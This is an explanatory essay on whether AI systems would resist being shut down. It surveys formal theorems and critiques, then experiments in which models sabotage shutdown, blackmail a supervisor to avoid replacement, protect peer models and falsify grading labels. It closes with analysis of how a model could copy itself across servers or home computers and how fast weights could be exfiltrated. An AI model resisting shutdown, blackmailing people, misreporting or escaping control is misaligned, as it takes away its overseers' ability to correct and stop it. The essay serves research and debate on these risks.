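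Rob could get a wrong answer from Alice because it misheard her, or because she was lying or deceiving herself. Designers might try to make Rob assume that people never mislead it, but an assistant that naive would be bad at many jobs.

Neth also questions whether an AI system would value information. The proof that waiting is best assumes that the robot maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcome, weighted by probability) and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. A system designed to pay special attention to the worst case may reasonably avoid evidence that could mislead it. No realistic computer can revise its beliefs perfectly on large problems, so a real system could only approximate correct revision and might not have the certainty that the proof assumes.

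If Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable, ignoring her may be reasonable too. But designers turned to uncertainty because they could not write down what people want. They would instead have to give Rob the right initial beliefs about what people want, and Neth thinks that is probably just as hard.

The hotel example has low stakes, however, and the error rate Rob will accept from Alice rises with the size of the loss it thinks possible. If the bad outcomes averaged −500 instead of −5, Rob would keep asking Alice unless she was wrong more than about 45 per cent of the time, in which case it would do nothing. A robot that took the possibility of catastrophe seriously would therefore be fairly safe, and the danger comes from a robot that is confident and wrong about what counts as a catastrophe. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would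 permanently turn the sky orange, and it goes ahead because it is sure people will not mind.

### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game assumes the robot is trying to serve someone. Thornley drops that assumption and asks what follows if a system has consistent preferences and plans ahead.

Thornley's first theorem concerns a system that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. For example, the chance of a press might be 50 per cent if the system leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, the system will always try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and will always try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which it is off.

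Most of the conditions are hard for a competent planner to avoid, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The conclusion depends most on the condition that the system has no preference about interfering with the button itself, only about what happens as a result.

The first theorem matters mainly if systems have preferences about staying on, and the second theorem makes such preferences likely in a useful system. Consider a system that looks for facts and can find from zero to five of them, in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must therefore prefer a long run with four to the short run with three. The same reasoning applies to any number of facts, so the system can be indifferent between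 a given short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the system must have a preference in at least 30 of them.

This argument depends on completeness, the assumption that for any two options the system either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. People often violate it. Someone torn between two careers usually remains torn if one of them offers an extra £100 a year. If she had found the careers exactly equal, the £100 would have decided it. Thornley calls this kind of indecision a preferential gap.

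His third theorem says that the more patient a system is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. Suppose a system would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it expected someone to shut it down tonight, it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find the 101. Patience is part of what makes a system useful, so a useful system may interfere with the button even when it has to give something up to do so.

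An obvious remedy is to train the system to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. Developers could penalise the system for blocking the button, but it might mislead people, threaten them or build a decoy. Training against each trick might teach it to avoid only those tricks, rather than interference in general. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the system had an unusually good opportunity to interfere. This is a strong argument that developers could not be sure the training had worked, but it is not evidence that the training would fail.

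### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Thornley takes a system's preferences as given. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind ask which preferences training is likely to produce. Alexander Turner and colleagues had already shown that most possible goals give a system a reason to seek power, but developers do not pick goals at random, so Krakovna and Kramar consider only the goals that fit a system's training.

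Many goals can be consistent with the same training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Suppose a system faces a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutting down the best choice. For example, the goal might give 5 points for being off and 1 point for each visit to a certain room, with all possible visits adding up to 3 points after later ones are discounted. Shutting down then earns more. If the two rewards are swapped, the visits are worth 15 points in total and being off is worth 1, so the system carries on. The swapped goal fits the training just as well, because neither the room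 nor the shutdown came up in training.

Each room that the system can keep returning to allows another swap. With *n* such rooms, there are *n* goals that lead the system to avoid shutdown for every one that leads it to shut down, so it avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. With nine rooms, that is 90 per cent. The asymmetry arises because the system can collect the reward for shutting down only once.

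To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals consistent with that training. They call this a simplifying assumption, along with the assumptions that the system learns a goal, that it cares enough about the future, and that nothing it can reach from the new situation appeared in training. If training favours some of these goals over others, the share of goals is a poor guide to what the system will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to Turner's theorems, that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave.

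### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes how it is used to answer the suggestion that people could simply shut down a dangerous AI system. A common reply is that it is difficult to design a competent system that would let them. He argues that this difficulty supports the claim of existential risk only if it arises when the system's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe and people have asked it to stop. The example of a robot that ignores an order to stop making coffee does not show that the difficulty arises in those circumstances.

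The argument from instrumental convergence needs two additions before it reaches this conclusion. First, it needs an account of the system's goals and how much weight each has. A system may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, and survival might help with one and conflict with another. Second, the argument must still apply during a catastrophe, which would itself ruin many goals. The coffee robot, for example, would have nobody left to serve. The conclusion would follow if the system placed no value on human welfare, or if something else mattered more to it, but Thorstad points out that these are strong premises and that Bostrom's thesis does not contain them.

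Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that they do defend those premises, by arguing that training can easily produce aims nobody intended. The critique therefore seems most effective against people who think instrumental convergence is sufficient by itself. It makes the argument for shutdown resistance depend on the claim about unintended aims, which was always the more doubtful part.

#### What a request changes

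Thorstad compares Thornley's system to his own dog, who would prefer to eat the disgusting things he picks up on walks but prefers to drop them when told to. The first theorem describes only what the system would prefer when nobody has asked it to shut down.

A request could change the system's behaviour in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, especially if people explain why they are worried, so a system that cared about the consequences might decide to stop. This is also the reasoning in the off-switch game. Second, a system might value respecting people's wishes in itself. It would then no longer be indifferent to whether it had interfered with its button, because interfering after a request would be disobedience, so the theorem would not apply.

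Thornley's 2024 paper had already partly answered this by arguing that nobody could be sure such an attitude was general or strong enough. Thorstad responds that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the system is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. He argues that a system may fail to do everything people want without being nearly that bad, just as his dog "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me".

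The point about requests reveals a gap in the argument from the theorem to catastrophe. But it depends on the system believing the request and caring about the reasons for it, and Neth's objection applies to the first condition. A system confident that its plan was good could conclude that the people asking it to stop were mistaken. The deceptive system Bostrom described would understand the request but have other aims. Someone also has to notice the danger in time to make a request, and Wiener thought people might not.

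#### Situations that training did not cover

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's treatment of an AI system's goals as chosen at random. Most people have never come across an unattended albino snake, but they would not steal one, because they have learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. If training placed no constraint on new situations, an AI system that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely to learn a goal that favoured taking the albino snake as one that favoured leaving it. Current AI systems instead learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them fairly reliably to new cases. They might likewise learn that they should honour requests to shut down.

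This seems correct, so nobody should quote a figure like 90 per cent as the probability that a real system would resist. A weaker worry remains, because systems sometimes generalise wrongly, as the agent in CoinRun did. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests and situations with catastrophic risks, and that adding more could improve safety. Fairly reliable behaviour in new situations would be enough for most purposes, but perhaps not for a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

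Thorstad also considers the experiments on shutdown resistance and finds them too limited to supply the missing premises. He concludes that the case for catastrophic resistance is incomplete, which does not mean that resistance is unlikely.

### Systems with no preference about how long they run

If completeness causes the problem in the second theorem, a designer could try to build a system with incomplete preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on an online forum, argues that the behaviour people want requires such preferences. A useful system should be willing to give up resources to get a better result while it is on, but should never give them up to change whether it is on or off. No system with complete preferences can do both across a wide range of outcomes.

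Thornley has developed this idea with several colleagues, and Thorstad describes a 2026 version by Carissa Cullen and others. Their rule is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A fact-finding system that followed it would prefer five facts to four in a ten-minute run, but would have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run. It would therefore have no reason to prevent a shutdown in order to run longer.

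To train such systems, the team uses a reward scheme called DReST, which pays less when an agent keeps repeating runs of the same length. The agent learns to choose among the available lengths at random. The researchers then give it two scores:

- Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if it chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
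- Usefulness measures how well the agent does in the time it has. In a game about collecting coins, it is the number of coins collected as a share of the most that a run of that length allows.

Agents trained in simple grid games came close to the maximum on both scores. Thorstad argues that an agent can score highly on usefulness and still achieve less than an ordinary agent would. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect at most one coin in the shorter run and two in the longer one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both get full marks for usefulness because each collects every coin it can in the time available. If the longer run allowed 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent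 would average 50.5.

Thorstad calls this a safety tax and says the loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. The number of coins lost can grow that way, but with only two possible run lengths, a neutral agent always gets at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

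How much this loss in performance matters depends on who decides how long a system runs. If people decide, they can get the longer run by leaving the system on. The loss is more serious for a system that has to look after itself, such as a robot on Mars that must recharge its own battery. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because an agent that extends its run to collect more coins is showing the same preference that could lead it to resist shutdown. Thorstad asks whether the danger is likely enough to justify the loss.

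#### Whether the gaps would last

Incomplete preferences might also not last. Suppose a system prefers a good day's work to a poor one, but has no preference between either and being off. It could arrange to be off on some days that would have gone poorly, and prevent an equal number of shutdowns on days that would go well. The number of shutdowns would stay the same and the work would improve, but people would no longer control when the system was shut down. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls this trammelling.

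In a reply below the post, Thornley adds another rule, Timestep Dominance. The system compares two options separately for each time at which a shutdown might come. If one option is never worse and sometimes better, the system must not choose the other. Suppose a system produces 1 unit of work in the first hour if it leaves the shutdown button alone and 0 if it blocks the button. If there is a second hour, it produces 2 units either way. Leaving the button alone then yields 1 unit if the shutdown comes after one hour and 3 if it comes after two, while blocking it yields 0 or 2. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases, so the rule forbids blocking it, no matter how much longer blocking would keep the system running.

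This works only if resisting shutdown always hinders the system's work. That is plausible, since resisting takes time and energy, but a system might find a way to resist that also helped with it. Grid games cannot show whether a much more capable system would follow the rule.

It may also be possible to combine the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person whose preferences it must learn. The system would have both the off-switch robot's uncertainty and the preferential gaps of a POST agent.

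### Systems that seek shutdown

Russell wrote that an AI system would try to preserve itself given "more or less any definite objective". One exception is the objective of being off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, develops a proposal that Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had also made. Designers would give a system the primary goal of shutting down, make that goal difficult to achieve, and add the useful task as a secondary goal. A system too weak to reach its off switch would work on the task, while one strong enough to be dangerous would turn itself off.

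Conitzer imagines two enclosures, one inside the other. The outer one would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability could get out of it and reach an off switch just outside. For instance, if designers were worried about a system gaining free access to the internet, they could create a public web page that shut the system down as soon as anyone visited it. A system that could reach the internet, or persuade a person to visit the page, would use that ability to turn itself off before doing anything else with it.

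The arrangement resembles the safety valve on a boiler, which opens when the pressure gets too high. Its advantage is that the system would try to set off the alarm, whereas a system with most other goals would try to avoid detection. Designers could also use it alongside other safety methods.

Conitzer acknowledges several ways the design could go wrong. The system might destroy a great deal to make sure it stays off, or create other AI systems to prevent anyone from restarting it. Designers might overlook a dangerous ability that does not let the system open the inner enclosure. Under some theories of rational choice, the system should even help similar systems shut down, because its doing so would be evidence that they would help it. And if a useful system kept turning itself off, its owners would be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure until the shutdowns stopped, which would defeat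 the purpose of the design.

A system of this kind tries to cause its own shutdown, which violates the second requirement in Thornley's problem. Thorstad omits that requirement from his version, on the grounds that it may be good for a system to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The disagreement is partly about how the system brings about shutdown, since a system that pressed its own shutdown button would do no harm, but one that frightened people into pressing it might do a lot.

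### Evidence that would settle the question

The theorems show which assumptions lead to resistance, but only evidence about real systems can show whether those assumptions hold. The most informative tests would put systems that could interfere with their own shutdown in situations unlike their training, then clearly ask them to stop, with reasons, when stopping meant abandoning a goal. If capable systems often refused, Thorstad's main objection would be much weaker. Compliance would be weaker evidence against the theorems' relevance, because a system waiting for a better opportunity to resist would also comply. To tell the difference, researchers would need a reliable way to identify a system's aims from its internal workings. The case for POST depends on whether agents doing real work can keep the property as they become more capable, and on whether developers would accept the loss in performance.

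## What experiments on shutdown resistance have found

Since 2025, researchers have been testing AI agents for shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays a stop, whatever its cause. If agents resist because having a goal gives them a reason to keep running, people who think advanced AI is a different kind of hazard gain evidence that the theorems could not provide. Resistance caused by misread instructions looks more like the sort of fault that Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to find and fix. Accident researchers would worry either way, since a stop command that fails is dangerous.

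### The Palisade study

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

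Thorstad does not find this surprising. The models had a task, nobody had told them to accept shutdown, and as far as they could tell it would only interrupt their work. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they said that the instruction took priority over all others, a wording that an operator might not think of in an emergency.

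### Confusion, unfinished work or self-preservation

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test in 2025 and read the written reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so their figures are not comparable with Palisade's. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown and in 84 per cent when they told it in advance to allow one. It sometimes thought it should accept shutdown by doing nothing, so they explained how to comply. When they also said that shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

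Two further tests helped separate the possible causes. In one, the researchers kept the clear instructions but told Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more, but Gemini complied every time. In the other, they went back to the unclear instructions and asked it to shut down only after it had handed in its answers. It again complied every time, which suggests the unfinished maths had been the obstacle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs of each test.

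Confusion also contributed. In a third of Gemini's original failures, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. The same possibility appeared in 89 per cent of the much rarer failures that remained after the advance instruction.

These results are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in those models. They cannot rule out a weak one, because a clear order might outweigh a preference without removing it. Even 1,000 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which could mean thousands of failures for a model that people run millions of times. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own test, those instructions worked less well than DeepMind's.

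A member of the Palisade team has since agreed with Nanda that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to finish the task. That explanation offers limited reassurance, because a robot that blocks its off switch to fetch the coffee is also trying to finish its task. The source of the goal matters more. If the goal comes from the instructions, people can add a sentence saying that shutdown takes priority, but they may have no such remedy for a goal the system acquired in training.

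### The blackmail study

Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in June 2025. In its best-known scenario, a model handles email at a fictional company and learns from the messages that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

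The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat reports that leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when they faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's. When the researchers removed the conflict by saying that the replacement would have exactly the same goals, most models still blackmailed the supervisor. Wanting to finish the task is a poor explanation for this, since the replacement would have continued the work. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the description of the replacement or reasoned that losing them would be bad for the company. Lynch and his co-authors could not say how much each reason contributed, but suspected a combination.

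According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic emphasised that it had limited the models' choices to push them towards certain actions, and the researchers said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. The inbox contained a secret affair and a deadline, which made blackmail an obvious option. The rates therefore describe what models did when little else would have worked, and they cannot be used to estimate how often an office assistant would resort to blackmail. Unlike the maths problems, however, this scenario involved serious harm to a person.

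### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The company now thinks the blackmail by earlier models came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and that later safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, did too little to discourage bad behaviour in agents that use tools.

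Anthropic found that training a model on good behaviour in scenarios much like the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the values behind each decision, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Anthropic got the same improvement from much less data of a quite different kind, in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. This supports Thorstad's claim that models can learn general principles and apply them to new cases. But Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

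Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models from different developers in *ShutdownMod*. Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorems, is a co-author. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work and noted how each model responded. The requests ranged from a plain order to a notice that the company's systems were down and the computers were needed. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator.

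Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers at work. The next table gives results for the command-line tasks and for smaller experiments in which the models had no way to check a request, and in which the researchers hid a fake request in a file or search result.

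| Model | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

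An agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy for an attacker to disable, so a failure to stop is not always a mistake. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it could not verify, and none of those it could verify. But doubt about the sender can't fully explain the failures, because in 77 per cent of the failures involving unsigned requests, the models carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay.

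Some models also kept going after they had confirmed that a request was genuine. These cases make up 61 per cent of the failures on the developers' recordings, but under 1 per cent of the requests there. Some look like slips, because the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In others, the unfinished task seems to have influenced the model's decision. Kimi K3 verified one shutdown request and then put it off because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. On another occasion, it received an order to stop that mentioned its budget was nearly spent, and it treated the order as a reason to hurry.

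Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, used the maths problems again in October 2026 to test a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model disabled the shutdown in 39 per cent of runs when given only a warning, and in 2.56 per cent when clearly instructed to allow the shutdown, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Fangcun judged the model safer in many respects than DeepSeek's earlier ones and cautioned that the result did not show a conscious attempt to survive. In another test, though, the model freed some memory by shutting down a program that a second agent was running, despite an explicit order to leave that program alone.

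### Models that protect other models

An agent might also resist another system's shutdown. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes did this while grading another model's work or managing the files it depended on. Some gave the other model better marks than it deserved, which kept it from being shut down, and some saved a copy of its weights. "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all", Song told Fortune (2026). The models had learned about the other system from documents they found during the task.

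The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect one another, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might have "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). Solidarity now looks the least likely. When other researchers repeated the experiments with a human employee who would lose his job in place of the second model, the models protected him about as much. They also confirmed that models do more for a partner they have worked well with. The size of the effect was less consistent, and for Gemini 3 Flash even the original team got different results when it reran its tests.

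A study from Stuttgart and Oxford put AI agents in charge of monitoring another system and switching it off if necessary. The agents tried to hinder the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild. One agent said that shutting down the other system would be like murder if its memory were lost.

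Companies increasingly use one model to check another, so it matters for safety whether models judge each other accurately. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. In every case, the other model had refused on ethical grounds. When the researchers said they would use a "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview labelled the refusal compliant 86 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 17 per cent when they reversed the consequence, so the model seems to have chosen labels for their effects.

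Mythos was protecting another model's behaviour here rather than preventing its shutdown, but corrigibility covers correction as well as shutdown. Most of the deception disappeared when the researchers gave Mythos an honest way to object by letting it decline to give a label. It then mostly declined, and gave the false label only 4 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the much lower rates of deception they found in other companies' models do not show that those models are more honest.

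### Whether the models knew they were being tested

A model could look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In the 2025 blackmail study, models were far more likely to blackmail when their written reasoning treated the situation as real, as jeybird248 notes in *Literature Review*.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, the developer's report on the model's tests. Anthropic declined to publish full results for the blackmail scenario and two similar ones because Haiku had often produced text stating that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. The run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, and this problem casts doubt on those scores.

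Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to show how often it recognizes a test. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the model before it, but Anthropic found that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Claude Opus 4.8*, also by thezvi, reports that Opus 4.8 said more often than other recent models that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties, but that finding depends on how reliable the tests were.

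Suspecting a test might also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Gemini suspected that the shutdown warning was a puzzle, which seems to have led it to look for a solution. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with research it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. It also wrote more often than any other model that it might be in a test. It interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote this and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made any difference.

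Using recordings of real work may make tests harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models judge how likely each of their transcripts was to come from a test. The estimates averaged 0.79 for the developers' recordings with a stop request added, 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use, and about 0.95 or higher for the standard tasks. The altered recordings therefore looked no more like tests to the judges than real work did, but the models under test might notice things that the judges missed.

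### How sceptics and worried researchers read the results

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too, unless developers do something about it. He gives four reasons not to infer from the Palisade study that they would resist during a catastrophe:

- Continuing with the maths problems would not have caused any significant harm.
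- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe, and the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the models it tested.

Results since June 2026, when Thorstad was writing, have weakened his points about the single task and the single model. Resistance has appeared in several kinds of work, and in October Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient models while Qwen did worst. His point about instructions has held up better, because clear orders and a way to verify them prevented most failures. The largest gap in the evidence on stop requests is still that the tests put no serious harm at stake. A model that ignores an order to stop fixing a program might well obey if warned that people would otherwise die.

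More worried researchers answer that these results are what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts for weak systems. The models already act as if staying on were useful for their tasks, but for now they give more weight to clear instructions. Developers can write an instruction about shutdown because they expect the problem, but they cannot write one for every harmful shortcut that a more capable system might find. Training on longer tasks may also strengthen the tendency to finish regardless of the consequences. Sceptics can reply that if a plain sentence reliably overrides a model's other aims, much of the problem of controlling AI is easier than people feared.

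That reply applies only if the model's goal comes from its instructions. Biyani and colleagues tested only such goals, and they acknowledge that a model that acquired unintended goals in training might resist more. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the shutdown request would also get a perfect score on their tests.

An experiment could test the two readings by using their recordings of real work with two groups of models. The researchers would state a goal in one group's instructions and train the other group to pursue the same goal without ever stating it. They would let the models influence whether a stop request was sent, then send a verified request explaining that continuing would hurt people. If Thorstad is right, both groups should nearly always stop, and the explanation should help. If the worried researchers are right, the models with the trained goal should resist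 more often or work to prevent the request, and clearer wording should make little difference. Obedience would be much stronger evidence if the researchers could tell from a model's internal workings that it had not recognised the test. Resistance would show that a trained goal can override a clear request, but because the researchers would have trained that goal deliberately, they would still need to find out how often ordinary training produces one.

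## Could a system spread across many computers be switched off?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to copy itself to computers where nobody could unplug it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an AI system needs chips, electricity and money, which other people own and can withhold. Accident researchers care more about whether anyone has the authority and information to order a shutdown in time. The dispute is mostly about whether every copy could be removed, which depends largely on where the copies are and whether the owners of those computers want them there.

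### Where the copies are

The simplest case is a model that runs only on servers its developer owns or rents. The developer can end every run, and so can the cloud company that owns the machines. If neither did, a government might try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not legally do this quickly, even if they could identify the hardware the system was running on. Data centres also have backup power, which kept some of them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If the companies refused to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route would be through the courts. That could be slow, but shutting down the machines is technically easy for anyone who can enter the building with the company's cooperation.

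A model that has left its developer's servers is harder to stop. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risk, describes one way this could happen in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. In his scenario, a system contacts a cloud company, finds a way to run on its hardware, and spreads by hacking more machines or getting money to pay for them. "They can't unplug you", he says of the developer. The cloud company still could, once it knew it was hosting the system. Most owners of rented or hijacked computers would want to help shut it down, so the main difficulty would be finding the copies.

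A person who stole a model's weights would hide the model and restart it whenever someone shut it down. Police could seize the thief's computers if the computers were in a country that cooperated. A government that had stolen a model could ignore requests to stop using it.

No one can recall weights once a developer has published them, and a leak may be just as permanent. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing the files directly. A website can delete its copy and a cloud company can ban a model from its machines, but anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can still run it. People also modify published models, so a search for the original file would miss many modified versions.

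### What a large model needs

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the weights come to about 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes. Many accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Since

1,050 ÷ 80 ≈ 13.1

the model needs at least 14 of them just to hold the weights. Fourteen would leave 70 gigabytes of working memory for all the tasks in progress. Manufacturers commonly put eight accelerators in a server, so in practice an operator would probably use two servers. At full load these would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as more than a dozen average American homes.

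A good gaming computer might have a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 66 such computers to hold the model. A model can be divided among home computers, but each fragment of text it produces has to pass through all 66 in turn. If each step took 30 milliseconds, the model would need about two seconds per fragment, and more than half an hour for a page or two of text. In 2022 a research project called Petals ran a model of 176 billion parameters on volunteers' computers in this way, at about one fragment a second. Such a system can work on many tasks at once, but it has to find a replacement whenever somebody turns off one of the computers.

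A model of this size therefore could not hide on home computers as a virus does. It could hide much more easily in a data centre, where two busy servers among thousands would attract little attention as long as someone paid the bill.

The argument from hardware is much weaker for smaller models. Operators can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows the minimum hardware needed for the weights alone. Its third row is an invented example.

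| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1,050 GB | 14 accelerators |
| 1.05 trillion | ½ | 525 GB | 7 accelerators |
| 120 billion | ½ | 60 GB | 1 accelerator |
| 27 billion | ½ | 13.5 GB | 1 gaming graphics card |

The last row is the size of Qwen 3.8 27B, which failed to stop more often than any other model in the ShutdownMod tests on command-line tasks. A model like that could run on millions of home computers. It is less capable than the leading models, but in 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one home graphics card were about a year or less behind the leading ones. If that gap holds, the need for a data centre only delays the problem, though defenders would presumably have the larger models by then.

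Storing a model also takes far less equipment than running it. The full 1.05 terabytes would fit on an external hard drive. Authorities could therefore stop every run and still not know whether they had removed every copy. A stored copy does nothing until somebody runs it, so for most purposes stopping the runs would be enough, provided that people kept watching for new ones.

The file's size also gives a developer some time to notice a theft. Transferring it would take about 23 hours over a connection that sends 100 megabits a second, but only 14 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, which is common in data centres. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights, which seems easier than searching for the copies later.

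### Conficker and Bitcoin

People who doubt that anyone could stop a distributed AI system often point to software that has survived attempts to get rid of it. Conficker, a computer worm, began to spread between Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited the month before, but many owners had not installed it. The worm blocked security updates and checked for new instructions at a long list of internet addresses that changed every day. Security companies and the organisations that register addresses worked out the lists in advance and took control of the addresses. This largely cut the worm off from its makers, but nearly a million computers were still infected six years later.

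The defenders had thus prevented most of the harm without removing every copy. Conficker lasted because it was small, ran on ordinary computers, and rarely gave their owners a reason to look for it. Mistral Large 4 has none of these advantages. Its weights are millions of times larger than the worm, and anyone whose accelerators it was using would soon notice that they were busy. But unlike Conficker, a capable AI system might invent a new way in after someone had fixed the old one, and it would not have to look for instructions at addresses that defenders could predict.

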